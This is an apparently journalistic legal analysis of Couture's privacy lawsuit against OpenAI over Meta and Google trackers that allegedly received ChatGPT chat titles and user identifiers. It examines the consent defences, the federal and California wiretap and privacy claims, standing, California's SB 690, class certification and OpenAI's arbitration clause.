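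OpenAI's older policy also combines a general permission with a more specific reassurance. It said that prompts might go to suppliers, but also that those suppliers worked only for OpenAI and that OpenAI did not share data for behavioural advertising. A user who read this could reasonably conclude that Meta would not add the topics of their chats to its advertising data, as Couture alleges it did.

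OpenAI's consent defence is stronger for Google Analytics than for the Meta Pixel. It listed web analytics providers as a type of supplier, and Google Analytics is made to measure how people use a website. OpenAI also tells users in its cookie policy about cookies and pixels from other companies, including for "supporting marketing efforts". A careful reader of these disclosures would know that ChatGPT.com might contain outside trackers, but not that a tracker might receive the topic of a chat.

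Even for Google, the permission covers only work done on OpenAI's instructions. A company can use Google Analytics only to measure its website, or it can choose settings that let Google use the data for other purposes. If OpenAI chose the narrower arrangement and Google respected it, much of the consent defence would be a real obstacle for Couture. Her lawyers allege that Google and Meta used the data for their own advertising businesses. Huff must assume this is true at this stage if the complaint makes it plausible.

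The new policy makes it harder for OpenAI to treat Meta as merely a supplier. OpenAI states in the policy that its marketing partners are not service providers, and in a help article it describes them as companies "like social networks and large advertising platforms". Facebook and Google Ads fit that description. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* cites Instagram, which Meta owns, as an example of a platform where OpenAI promotes itself using shared cookie IDs and email addresses.

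OpenAI could answer that the same company can have two roles. Google, for example, might measure traffic on ChatGPT.com as a supplier and separately show ads for ChatGPT as a marketing partner. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why either role would cover a chat title that ended up in Google's or Meta's own advertising data. A supplier was supposed to use the title only for OpenAI, and a marketing partner was not supposed to receive conversations at all. OpenAI's strongest response would be to show that Meta and Google used the title only as suppliers, which requires evidence of what they did with it.

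OpenAI would gain little by arguing that a title is not part of the conversation. MediaPost quotes OpenAI as arguing in court that users knew information "including their prompts" might go to third parties. If a title is different enough from a prompt to fall outside OpenAI's public assurance about conversations, it may also fall outside the disclosure about prompts.

OpenAI is clearer about the identifiers. In the same help article, it says it shares cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed emails or phone numbers, and that partners can use them to find the matching account. If Couture had adequate notice of the policy and the linked article, she would find it hard to argue that OpenAI hid the sharing of her hashed email after 30 April. The article does not help OpenAI on the topic of her query, because the only other data it lists is basic commercial and browsing information, such as whether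 someone has signed up for the free version.

### Questions about health and money

Couture's amended complaint cites OpenAI's own reports on health and finance questions to argue that the company invited users to share private information. According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI replies that its warning about vendors and service providers covers prompts on any subject.

OpenAI is right about the wording, which counts all prompts as personal data and allows suppliers to process them, with no separate rule for medical questions. Such a rule would also be strange, because ChatGPT cannot answer a question about cancer without processing it somewhere, possibly on a cloud company's computers. Someone who asks that question has probably accepted that OpenAI's suppliers will handle it.

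But this answers only part of Couture's complaint. A person can expect a hospital's computer supplier to store their records without expecting it to use them to sell advertising. The lack of an exception for health shows that suppliers may handle health questions on OpenAI's behalf, but it does little to show that they may keep the topics for their own use. And if OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a place to discuss health, a reasonable user would be less likely to read a general clause about suppliers as permitting such use.

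OpenAI also says in its policies that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. WIRED noticed that this assurance was missing from the new policy on 1 May, and OpenAI called the removal an error and added a similar sentence. OpenAI does not define which data counts as sensitive. The assurance covers what OpenAI does, so it does not directly limit Meta or Google. It could still add to a user's impression that personal subjects would get more protection.

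Both sides can draw on earlier cases about health websites. In *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), Facebook users complained that the company had collected data about their visits to cancer websites. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because Facebook had disclosed that it tracked people on other sites and used the data for advertising. The judges found this general disclosure adequate even though the pages were about medical subjects. The decision was unpublished, so Huff does not have to follow it.

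In *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation* (2022), Judge William Orrick found a similar general disclosure inadequate for data from hospital websites and patient portals. Meta had told Facebook users that it collected data from other sites, but not specifically that it might obtain health information from their dealings with their medical providers. Orrick did not think Meta had established consent, although he had other reasons for refusing the immediate order the patients wanted against it.

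ChatGPT falls somewhere between these cases. Its users are not its patients, but a question typed into a private chat can reveal more than a visit to a public page about cancer, because the person describes their own concern. OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health questions makes Couture's case more like those involving hospital websites. Much would also depend on how revealing the chat's title was.

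### What Facebook and Google users agree to

Meta tells users in its privacy policy that it receives information about their activity on other websites, including through the Meta Pixel, whether or not they are logged in. Google also tells users that websites using its services share information with it. These statements are more direct than OpenAI's supplier clause because they come from the companies that allegedly received the data and describe the kind of tracking at issue.

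*Smith* makes this a serious argument. If a Facebook user consented to Facebook tracking visits to cancer websites, OpenAI can say that Couture consented to Meta tracking her on ChatGPT.com. OpenAI would then have to show that she accepted Meta's and Google's terms, rather than that she noticed OpenAI's own policy. That may be easier because she says she has had accounts with both companies for several years.

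There is a circularity in this defence, however, because Meta says it requires other businesses to have the right to share people's data before they send it. A Facebook user who read that could reasonably expect OpenAI to have obtained permission first, and might not think that having a Facebook account gave OpenAI permission. Meta also forbids businesses from sending it health or financial information through its tracking tools, so a user who knew that rule would have had some reason to think that the topic of a medical question would not reach Meta.

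Facebook's and Google's terms also do not override what OpenAI said about its own site. A person can know that many websites use the Meta Pixel and still believe a company that says it does not share data for behavioural advertising. *Calhoun* supports reading the disclosures together in this way, although it involved several statements from one company rather than from three.

### Whether Huff can decide this without evidence

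Some judges still dismiss privacy suits because of a privacy policy. *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington & Burling's blog Inside Class Actions, describes a wiretapping suit over food bank websites that failed partly because the court found consent. It concludes that such arguments "remain viable" at this early stage of a case. Covington often defends companies in class actions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the voiceprint ruling also supports the conclusion.

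A defendant normally has to prove consent, which is difficult to do in a motion to dismiss. OpenAI can ask Huff to consider its terms and policies even if Couture did not attach them to her complaint, since courts can consider documents that a complaint relies on and some facts that nobody can reasonably dispute. But in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the Ninth Circuit warned judges not to let defendants use such documents to substitute their own version of the facts. Huff might accept that a policy existed on a certain date without assuming that Couture saw it.

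OpenAI faces a separate difficulty over what its policy means. In litigation over Facebook's sharing of user data with outside apps, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2019 that a company cannot get a claim dismissed on the basis of consent if a reasonable person could read its wording as not disclosing the practice. Huff does not have to follow that ruling, but it fits well with *Calhoun*, where Google could not win even after both sides had gathered evidence, because its statements conflicted.

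On that approach, OpenAI probably should not win the entire case on its own policy at this stage, because Couture can reasonably read the statement about behavioural advertising to mean that she did not agree to the tracking she alleges. OpenAI may have a better chance of a complete dismissal under Facebook's and Google's terms, especially if Huff finds *Smith* persuasive. The missing details of Couture's own queries help OpenAI here, because without them she will find it harder to show that the data went beyond the ordinary website tracking those companies disclose.

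Huff could also accept the defence for some of the tracking and reject it for the rest. Chhabria did something similar in 2019, when he found that some Facebook users had consented to some of the sharing but let most of the case continue. Huff could likewise find that Couture had agreed to ordinary analytics by OpenAI's suppliers, but not to Meta or Google using her chat titles for their own advertising.

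## Whether the tracking counts as wiretapping or invasion of privacy

Even if Couture never agreed to the tracking, she has to show that it broke one of the laws she is suing under. Her claim under section 631 of CIPA looks like the strongest, because that section does not let OpenAI give Meta and Google permission on its users' behalf. The federal wiretap claim is weaker because it depends on a disputed exception. Couture has not publicly identified a single query whose title went to either company, which leaves a gap in all four counts.

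According to MLex's summary, OpenAI objects that Couture recasts "ubiquitous" website technology as eavesdropping tools. This objection is of little use against the wiretap claims, since neither statute exempts a tool because it is common. It is more useful against the privacy claims, because common practice affects what people expect of a website and how offended they can reasonably be. No published account gives OpenAI's answers to the individual counts.

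### The federal wiretap claim

Under ECPA, Couture has to show that someone intentionally used a device to acquire the contents of her communication. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit decided that acquiring a message is an interception only if it happens during transmission, so copying the message from storage afterwards does not qualify.

The contents requirement is the easier part. The statute defines contents to include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a Facebook ID and the address of the page a user was viewing were not contents, because they were data about a communication rather than the message itself. The court added that a web address containing a user's search terms might be different.

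The title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" is much closer to a search term than to an ID number. It reveals what the user asked about, though OpenAI could argue that its own software wrote it. The Facebook ID and hashed email make the disclosure worse because they show who asked, but after *Zynga* they probably don't count as contents on their own.

Couture's harder problem is the party exception. Under ECPA, the federal wiretapping law, one person on a phone call can record it, or let someone else listen, without telling the other person, and the same rule covers electronic messages. A ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI, so OpenAI is a party to the conversation. OpenAI let Meta and Google receive data from that conversation by installing the code. In *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), the Ninth Circuit decided that Facebook was not a party when its code copied people's communications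 with other websites. That supports treating Meta as an outsider here, but ECPA allows an outsider to listen if one party agrees.

Her lawyers therefore need the crime-tort exception. Under it, OpenAI's permission gives no protection if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Without the exception, the federal count fails even if OpenAI hid the tracking from every user.

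The wrongful purpose generally has to go beyond the interception itself. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a television reporter had secretly filmed people working at a psychic hotline. The Ninth Circuit decided that the possible illegality of the filming was not enough for the exception to apply, and that the network would have needed a further wrongful aim, such as blackmail. It is therefore not enough for Couture to argue that the interception violated CIPA.

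Bursor & Fisher look for the further wrong in how the data was later used. They quote *Brown v. Google* (2021), a case about Google's data collection in private browsing mode, in which Judge Lucy Koh accepted that adding the data to existing user profiles could be a separate violation of state privacy law. By that reasoning, in Couture's case, sending the title to Meta would be the interception, and attaching it to her advertising profile would be the tort.

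This theory fits *Brown* better than it fits OpenAI, because Google allegedly both collected the data and built the profiles there. Couture accuses Meta and Google of building the profiles, so she has to show that OpenAI shared their purpose or explain why their purpose should count against OpenAI. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI sent data to Google for "marketing, advertising, and analytics purposes". OpenAI could answer that it wanted to measure its own marketing, as many other websites do, and did not intend to commit a tort.

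Judges disagree about whether that sort of answer is enough. In the hospital pixel litigation, Orrick noted in 2022 that several judges had refused to apply the exception when the defendant's main motive was to make money. Other judges have let such claims proceed, because a company can intend both to make an unlawful disclosure and to profit from it.

Patients suing hospitals often have a further argument that Couture probably lacks. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, makes it a crime for a healthcare provider to disclose identifiable patient information without permission, and that crime can count as the wrongful purpose the exception requires. But HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it probably does not cover an ordinary person's chat with ChatGPT. *R.C. v. Walgreen*, one of the rulings Bursor & Fisher cite for the exception, involved a pharmacy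 chain. A ChatGPT title that revealed a diagnosis would make the alleged invasion of privacy more serious, but it would not make OpenAI a healthcare provider under HIPAA.

It is also odd to say that OpenAI "intercepted" messages that people had sent to it. The complaint alternatively accuses OpenAI of procuring someone else to intercept them. However, the Fifth Circuit appeals court decided in *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000) that private plaintiffs cannot sue over procurement alone, though its rulings do not bind Huff. Couture's lawyers also accuse OpenAI of disclosing and using intercepted messages, but they must first prove that the interception was unlawful, which again depends on the crime-tort exception.

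### Section 631 and messages in transit

Unlike federal wiretap law, Section 631 has no exception for interception that only one party consents to, so OpenAI's permission does not protect Meta and Google. Under older California rulings, a party to a conversation is not liable for wiretapping it, but can be liable for helping an outsider do so. Couture has to show that Meta or Google read her messages, or tried to learn what they meant, while the messages were in transit or were being sent or received in California. She also has to show that OpenAI helped.

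OpenAI's argument about ordinary analytics gives some support to the view that Meta and Google were not outsiders. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California compared a company that recorded visits to its client's website to a tape recorder that the client used to record its own conversations. If Google only counted visits and reported the results to OpenAI, the same comparison would apply to Google Analytics.

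Other judges ask whether the supplier could use the data for itself. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a ruling about Invoca, whose software analyses businesses' phone calls. The judge adopted this "mere capability" test and found it satisfied by allegations that Invoca could use the data for its own purposes and did. Claims under sections 631 and 632 also survived in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*.

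Couture has a strong argument under the capability test. Meta and Google run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, and she alleges that each used the data for its own targeted advertising. Under the tape-recorder approach, she would need to support that allegation with more detail about how OpenAI set up the trackers, which she may not be able to get before discovery.

The requirement that the message be in transit is harder for her to meet. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a woman sued a treatment provider for eating disorders over the Meta Pixel on its website. After seeing evidence of how Meta handled the data, Chhabria ruled for the provider because he did not think Meta had read the contents while they were in transit. He also called the statute's language "a total mess" and asked California's legislature to fix it.

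Another federal judge in the same district, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, was more receptive in June 2026, when she refused to dismiss Jonathan Lynch's CIPA wiretap claim against Express Scripts, an online pharmacy service (Bloomberg Law, *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*, 2026). Lynch alleged that the company's Meta Pixel let Meta collect health information about him without his consent. The judge found it plausible that Meta had intercepted his communications in transit, since he alleged that Meta learned their contents before Express Scripts did.

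The ruling helps Couture because it involved the same tracker and the same statute, and came at the same early stage of a case. It is less helpful on timing. ChatGPT writes the title only after the prompt has arrived, so she cannot easily allege that Meta learned the topic of her question before OpenAI did.

Couture's best reply is probably that the title was also a message from ChatGPT to her. Section 631 covers messages being received as well as those in transit. OpenAI could answer that the trackers read a finished label from a page that had already loaded. A judge might reasonably leave that dispute for later, because it depends on what happened in the browser within about a second, and Couture alleges that the transmission was simultaneous. *Eating Recovery Center* suggests that she could survive the motion to dismiss on this point and still lose on it later.

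Couture must also connect OpenAI to Meta's and Google's reading of users' queries. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI "intended to help Meta and Google learn some meaning" of those queries. OpenAI chose to install the code, but the Stony Brook researchers think chatbot companies leak titles by accident. If OpenAI didn't know that the titles were going out, it could argue that it never meant to help anyone read them. The allegation would be much stronger if discovery turned up an internal warning that OpenAI ignored.

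### Section 632 and confidential conversations

Couture's section 632 claim requires a "confidential communication", which is a conversation in circumstances that reasonably suggest one participant wants to keep it between them. A conversation is not confidential if the participants should reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court decided that the test is whether a person could reasonably expect that nobody was listening or recording. The subject matters much less, so a conversation about football can be confidential, and a medical conversation may not be if it is shouted across a restaurant.

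This test makes the harmless Super Bowl example less of a problem for Couture, but judges have often been reluctant to treat online messages as confidential, because people know that computers store them and recipients can forward them. ChatGPT lists past chats beside the current one, so users can see that OpenAI keeps a record.

A user can know that OpenAI keeps a record of her chats without expecting Meta to get part of it. In *Brown*, Koh let a section 632 claim proceed partly because Google's statements gave people reason to think their private browsing was private. Couture could make a similar argument from OpenAI's email telling users that their conversations "are private", at least for chats after 30 April. For her earlier chats, she would have to rely on other statements by OpenAI or on the one-to-one form of the conversation.

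She must also show that someone used an "electronic amplifying or recording device". Legislators wrote these words in 1967 with physical equipment in mind, and judges disagree about whether software qualifies. Her lawyers say, without explaining why, that the Meta Pixel and Google Analytics are such devices. This weakness matters less under section 631, which covers reading a message by machine or "in any other manner".

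OpenAI could also challenge the section 632 claim because the complaint says Meta and Google did the eavesdropping or recording. Unlike section 631, section 632 has no clause about helping someone else do it. Couture's lawyers would have to persuade Huff that OpenAI itself used the trackers to record its users, or that some general rule about joint wrongdoing makes OpenAI liable for what Meta and Google did. Of the two California wiretap claims, this one looks easier for OpenAI to defeat.

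### Reasonable expectations and highly offensive conduct

To prove intrusion upon seclusion, part of the last count, Couture must show that OpenAI intentionally intruded on something she could reasonably expect to keep private, in a way that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. The claim under the California Constitution is similar but requires an "egregious breach" of social norms. Judges usually consider the two claims together and look at how sensitive the information was, how the company got it and why it wanted it.

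The technology is widely used, which helps OpenAI here. In *Low v. LinkedIn* (2012), Koh dismissed privacy claims over LinkedIn's alleged disclosure of user IDs and the profile pages people had viewed, because she did not find the conduct serious enough. In *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), a California appeals court described a shop's collection of customers' addresses for marketing as "routine commercial behavior". Couture will probably lose this count if OpenAI can persuade the court that her case is similar.

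The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic in the Facebook tracking case. Facebook had allegedly kept collecting people's browsing data after they logged out, despite suggesting that it would not. The judges thought users could reasonably expect privacy in those circumstances, and that deciding whether the tracking was highly offensive required more evidence. They considered both the secrecy of the tracking and what Facebook had told people. Couture can make a similar argument from OpenAI's old statement that it did not share data for behavioural advertising.

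Couture still needs facts about what OpenAI exposed. The amended complaint, which MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reported on 5 August, repeats that ChatGPT users had "reasonable expectations of privacy", but such an expectation does not make an intrusion highly offensive. Whether it is depends partly on whether Meta or Google learned something more revealing than her interest in a football match. The original complaint is also less credible because it accuses OpenAI of selling data to "dozens of parties" but identifies only two.

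It is also unclear who intruded. OpenAI received the prompts because Couture sent them, so her complaint is in effect that OpenAI passed information on. California has a separate tort for publicising private facts, but it usually requires disclosure to the public at large, and she has not brought that claim. To address this, her lawyers allege that OpenAI used the trackers to record her conversations, which would make OpenAI the intruder.

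### The Super Bowl and a diagnosis

Suppose one ChatGPT user's browser sends Meta the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", and another's sends "My Breast Cancer Treatment". The second title is invented, because nobody has published a captured ChatGPT title that reveals a diagnosis. Both browsers attach the user's Facebook ID, and neither user has consented.

| What the user must show | "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" | "My Breast Cancer Treatment" |
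|---|---|---|
| Contents of a communication (ECPA and section 631) | Probably | Probably |
| Interception in transit (ECPA and section 631) | Doubtful, because the title follows the question | Doubtful for the same reason |
| A crime or tort as the purpose (ECPA) | Difficult | Easier, but still disputed |
| A confidential communication (section 632) | Possible | Possible, with a somewhat better argument |
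| A highly offensive intrusion (privacy claims) | Unlikely | Plausible |
| A concrete injury (all claims in federal court) | Doubtful | Probably |

The technical elements of wiretapping barely change with the subject of a conversation, because the statutes protect the contents of dull conversations as well as intimate ones. Someone who secretly listens to a phone call about football has still tapped the phone. The subject matters more when a legal claim depends on how much harm the disclosure did. The Super Bowl example is therefore a decent illustration of contents, but it does little to show injury.

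A claim over a chat about cancer would not automatically succeed either. A title such as "Breast Cancer Treatment Options" could come from a nursing student or a worried relative, and would reveal less than one containing "my". ChatGPT might also generate a vaguer title, such as "Health Question", which would weaken even the argument that the title disclosed the contents of the chat. The company receiving the title would also have to be able to identify the user. If the browser blocked the Facebook cookies, Meta might learn that someone had asked about cancer without learning who.

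The titles of Couture's chats would answer many of these questions. She says her queries involved health and finances, which could make her situation similar to the cancer example, but a health query can be about anything from cold symptoms to a psychiatric diagnosis. ChatGPT stores the titles of past chats, so she can probably look hers up unless she has deleted them. She could describe a few in general terms or ask Huff to let her file them under seal. Known reports of the amended complaint do not mention her doing either.

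### Whether Couture has a concrete injury

The missing titles also matter to standing, the rule that a federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the harm must resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised, such as intrusion upon seclusion, and that a statutory violation alone is not enough. A plaintiff must meet this requirement even when seeking the fixed sums available under the wiretap statutes.

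The most important precedent for Couture is *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a Ninth Circuit decision. Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law after browsing a pet supply website that used Clarity, a Microsoft tool that records how visitors move around a page. The judges found that she had no standing because she had not identified any embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private information that the tool had collected. They compared the tracking to a shop assistant watching which aisles customers visit.

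A question about the Super Bowl would probably fail this test. The Facebook ID weakens the comparison with a shop assistant because Meta could name the person, but revealing that a named person looked up an old football result still does little harm. Revealing a named person's cancer treatment is clearly more serious. OpenAI would argue that Couture has not shown which kind of information the company sent about her.

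A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning around the start of October 2026, in a proposed class action over information that Meta had allegedly obtained from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles through its Pixel. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta got any personal or embarrassing information. People give the department private information, but the judge considered what Meta had received. By the same logic, Couture can't establish her own injury just by showing that other people tell ChatGPT their secrets.

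The July ruling on Google's Gemini assistant supports the same conclusion. Users of Google's email, chat and video meeting services accused the company of using Gemini to track their private communications. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge dismissed the suit because the users had not given enough detail about what data Google accessed or what future harm they might face, but let them amend it. Couture has more detail about how the tracking works, since her lawyers captured the code sending a title and identifiers, but she also lacks detail about her own data.

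In August, the plaintiffs suing Otter.ai did better. They accused the company of using its AI assistant to record and transcribe meetings without their consent. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee found a plausible injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their private conversations. She let the core claims under ECPA and CIPA go ahead, but dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims with permission to amend.

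Couture can cite this to show that capturing a private conversation is an injury even if nobody has yet misused it. But Otter.ai allegedly recorded and kept the conversations themselves, while Couture's evidence concerns short chat titles. The comparison would be closer if she could show that a title revealed the private part of a chat.

Known reports of OpenAI's motions do not mention standing, but federal judges have to consider it even if neither side raises it. If Huff finds the injury too vague, she would most likely let Couture add detail. A final dismissal for lack of standing would not decide whether the tracking was legal, and Couture could try again in state court. California courts do not apply the federal standing rule, and a plaintiff suing there under CIPA does not have to prove actual damages.

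### The narrowing of California's law

While Huff was considering the motion, California changed CIPA in a way that leaves Couture's claims in place. SB 690, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, stops individuals from suing websites and apps under CIPA's ban on "pen registers", devices that record who is communicating with whom but not what they say. Plaintiffs had used this ban against cookies and pixels that collected little more than visitors' IP addresses. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that the change also applies to pending claims in suits from the two years before it takes effect.

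Couture relies on sections 631 and 632, which the final version of SB 690 left unchanged. She did not bring a pen-register claim. Senator Anna Caballero's earlier drafts of the bill would have been far more dangerous to Couture's case. According to PPC Land, they would have amended both sections to add an exemption for a "commercial business purpose." OpenAI could have argued that analytics and marketing qualified.

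Before the new law, if Huff decided that a chat title was not contents, Couture's lawyers might have recast the Facebook IDs and other identifiers as pen-register data. They can no longer do that in a private suit. The title therefore matters even more to the California claims, because without it they rest on little except data about who was using the site.

Many other plaintiffs are moving towards Couture's approach. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, expect lawyers to turn pending pen-register claims into section 631 claims, which they say are harder to plead because plaintiffs must allege that someone intercepted the contents of a communication, and did so in transit. If Huff does not rule soon, she may therefore have more rulings on those two requirements to draw on.

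Legislators could still narrow section 631 itself. In its analysis of SB 690, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) acknowledged that judges find the section difficult to apply to online tracking, but called it "a key protection" that needed a more nuanced approach than a broad exemption. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that when Newsom signed the bill, he urged lawmakers to extend its limits to other website-tracking claims. A future change would affect Couture only if lawmakers made it apply to pending cases, as they did with SB 690.

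## Class certification, arbitration and the money at stake

There is no sign that Couture had asked Huff to certify a class by early December 2026. A plaintiff usually asks only after surviving a motion to dismiss and collecting evidence. Couture's own claim is probably worth thousands of dollars, but the same claims brought for a class could in theory be worth billions. A class of everyone who used ChatGPT.com looks hard to certify, but a narrower one seems realistic. OpenAI's arbitration clause could also keep most users out of court, though no published account suggests that the company has used it against Couture.

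### The proposed class and subclass

In the original complaint, Bursor & Fisher define the nationwide class as everyone whose "personally identifiable information and communications with ChatGPT" went to third parties because they used the website. The California subclass covers California residents who used the site while in the state. People who use only ChatGPT's phone apps are in neither class.

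The lawyers refer to a "class period" without giving dates. A plaintiff generally has two years to sue under ECPA but only one under CIPA, so the California wiretap claims may not cover tracking much before May 2025 unless users could not reasonably have discovered it sooner. The definition also does not limit the third parties to Meta and Google, or the class to people in the United States, although the lawyers describe the suit elsewhere as one for US residents. People cannot tell whether they belong to the class without knowing whether the site sent out their data, which is much of what the case is about.

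Couture's lawyers reserved the right to change the class definition. The MLex and Shopifreaks accounts of the amended complaint don't mention a change, but both are short.

### Applying Rule 23 to ChatGPT users

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the tests for a class action, and Couture would have to meet them with evidence, not just allegations.

Numerosity means the group is too large for everyone to join one lawsuit. This requirement is easy to meet here, since her lawyers estimate the class has millions of members. They expect to identify the members from OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's records. Gaps in those records would not necessarily prevent certification, because the Ninth Circuit decided in *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017) that a plaintiff does not have to prove in advance that she can identify every member.

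Commonality requires a question whose answer settles an important issue for all class members at once. One example is whether a chat title counts as the contents of a communication. If it doesn't, the wiretap claims probably fail for everyone.

To show typicality, Couture needs a claim that resembles the other class members' claims. She says she used Facebook and Google in the same browser as ChatGPT, so her claim resembles those of people who did the same. It is much less like the claim of someone with no Facebook account, whose browser could have sent Meta a title but no Facebook ID. Adequacy requires that she and her lawyers can represent the class well and have no conflict of interest with it. No conflict is publicly known, and Bursor & Fisher has won large class cases, including a $267 million verdict over robocalls in 2019.

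A class seeking damages must normally also show predominance, meaning that common questions outweigh individual ones, and superiority, meaning that a class action works better than alternatives such as separate lawsuits. Couture's lawyers say it isn't practical for people to sue alone. That is less obvious here than in a case about a few dollars each, because CIPA offers a successful plaintiff at least $5,000. But most users probably don't know that the site may have sent their chat titles anywhere, so few would sue without a class action.

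### One piece of code, many kinds of user

The main dispute would be over predominance. Couture can argue that OpenAI put the same scripts on the same website and published the same policies nationwide, so one expert could explain the code to one jury. OpenAI can respond that the scripts affected people differently, depending on who they were and what they did.

| Difference between users | Why it could matter | Where the answer might come from |
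|---|---|---|
| Account or no account | Whether and how the user accepted OpenAI's terms | OpenAI's account records |
| Date of use | Which privacy policy applied | Dates of the user's chats |
| Logged in to Facebook or Google | Whether the company receiving a title could tell whose it was | Meta's and Google's records |
| Browser protections | Whether the cookies or the title left the browser at all | Meta's and Google's records, or the user |
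| Subject of the chat | Whether the user suffered a concrete injury | Chat titles that OpenAI still stores |
| Knowledge of the tracking | Whether the user consented by carrying on anyway | Mostly the user |

Many of these differences would not require testimony from each person. Huff could divide the class at 30 April 2026, when OpenAI changed its policy, or limit it to people whose Facebook ID reached Meta together with a title. That class would be smaller but much easier to defend.

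OpenAI could also point out that the Stony Brook team saw Meta's tracker run on ChatGPT.com and the Madrid team did not, so the site may not have run the same code for everyone. OpenAI's own records could show how many users had each version.

Differences in what users chatted about are a harder problem. Under *TransUnion*, every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. A credit bureau in that case had wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible terrorists or criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to other businesses could recover for the false alerts. ChatGPT users whose chat titles were sent out are closer to those 1,853, but OpenAI could still argue from *Popa* that a title about football injured nobody. Someone might then have to sort millions of titles into private and harmless ones. Software could do most of that, but the two sides would still disagree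 about which titles are private.

OpenAI's consent defence makes it harder for the company to argue that users are too different to form a class. If its standard terms and privacy policy settle whether Couture consented, they probably settle it for everyone who accepted the same versions, which makes consent a common question. To defeat class certification, OpenAI would have to rely more on what each person had read or knew.

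### The Chrome and Flo Health cases

Google used that kind of argument successfully in the *Calhoun* litigation over its Chrome browser. The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in that case helps Couture on consent, but after the case returned to the trial court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in 2025 to certify the proposed class. She did so largely because users might have consented in different ways depending on what they knew about Google's data collection.

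The Chrome plaintiffs then continued with their individual claims. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims Google challenged. So a privacy claim can continue after the class has failed, but Google no longer faces damages for millions of people in that case.

In *Frasco v. Flo Health*, by contrast, Judge James Donato certified a nationwide class and a California subclass in May 2025. Users of Flo, a period-tracking app, had accused it of letting Meta and Google collect the information they entered, using software the two companies supplied for the app. Google and Flo settled, leaving Meta as the only defendant before the jury. After about three hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Meta had violated section 632 of CIPA.

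Meta asked Donato to decertify the class and set aside the verdict. He refused, and explained why in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025). Flo had given all its users the same privacy assurances, and the same software had collected their data. The companies argued that some users might have learned of the sharing from news articles. Donato thought a jury could decide that question for everyone "in one fell swoop", and noted that the companies had not tried to show that many users had read the articles. OpenAI could get the same answer if it relied on WIRED's story about its marketing cookies.

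However, the facts were more uniform in Flo's case than in Couture's. Every new user had to complete a survey that asked about her menstrual cycle or pregnancy, so all the class members had told the app similar things. ChatGPT users can ask about anything, and Couture has yet to show that their chat titles were generally private.

The claims also match only in part. Donato certified the section 632 claim against Meta and Google, the companies that received the data. OpenAI's position is closer to Flo's, and the certified claims against Flo were for breach of contract, invasion of privacy and breach of medical confidentiality. Donato refused to certify a section 631 claim after Meta raised objections specific to it. Section 631 looks like Couture's best individual claim, but it may not be the easiest to bring for a class.

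Couture may also have to narrow her privacy count, which brings claims for intrusion upon seclusion and under the California Constitution on behalf of people nationwide. Donato certified the intrusion claim for Flo users nationwide but limited the constitutional claim to Californians.

A newer ruling may help Couture more. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that, around the start of November 2026, a federal judge in California rejected Meta's arguments on predominance and certified four classes of Facebook users over tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites. The ruling makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that pixel cases are too individual for a class, although the Meta case involved only healthcare websites.

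### OpenAI's arbitration clause

OpenAI could avoid the class dispute through its US terms of December 2024. These require users to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, and forbid them to bring or join class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account.

OpenAI's dispute process starts with a form. In *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, the company asks for 60 days to settle a complaint, after which either side may begin arbitration. If the arbitration clause binds Couture and OpenAI enforces it, she could pursue only her own claim, in private. The US Supreme Court allowed companies to block class actions in this way in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

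No published account of OpenAI's two motions to dismiss, including the MLex summary of the second, mentions arbitration. OpenAI may have reserved its right to arbitrate in a footnote, which a short summary could easily omit. Couture may also have opted out of arbitration, in which case OpenAI would have no arbitration agreement to enforce against her.

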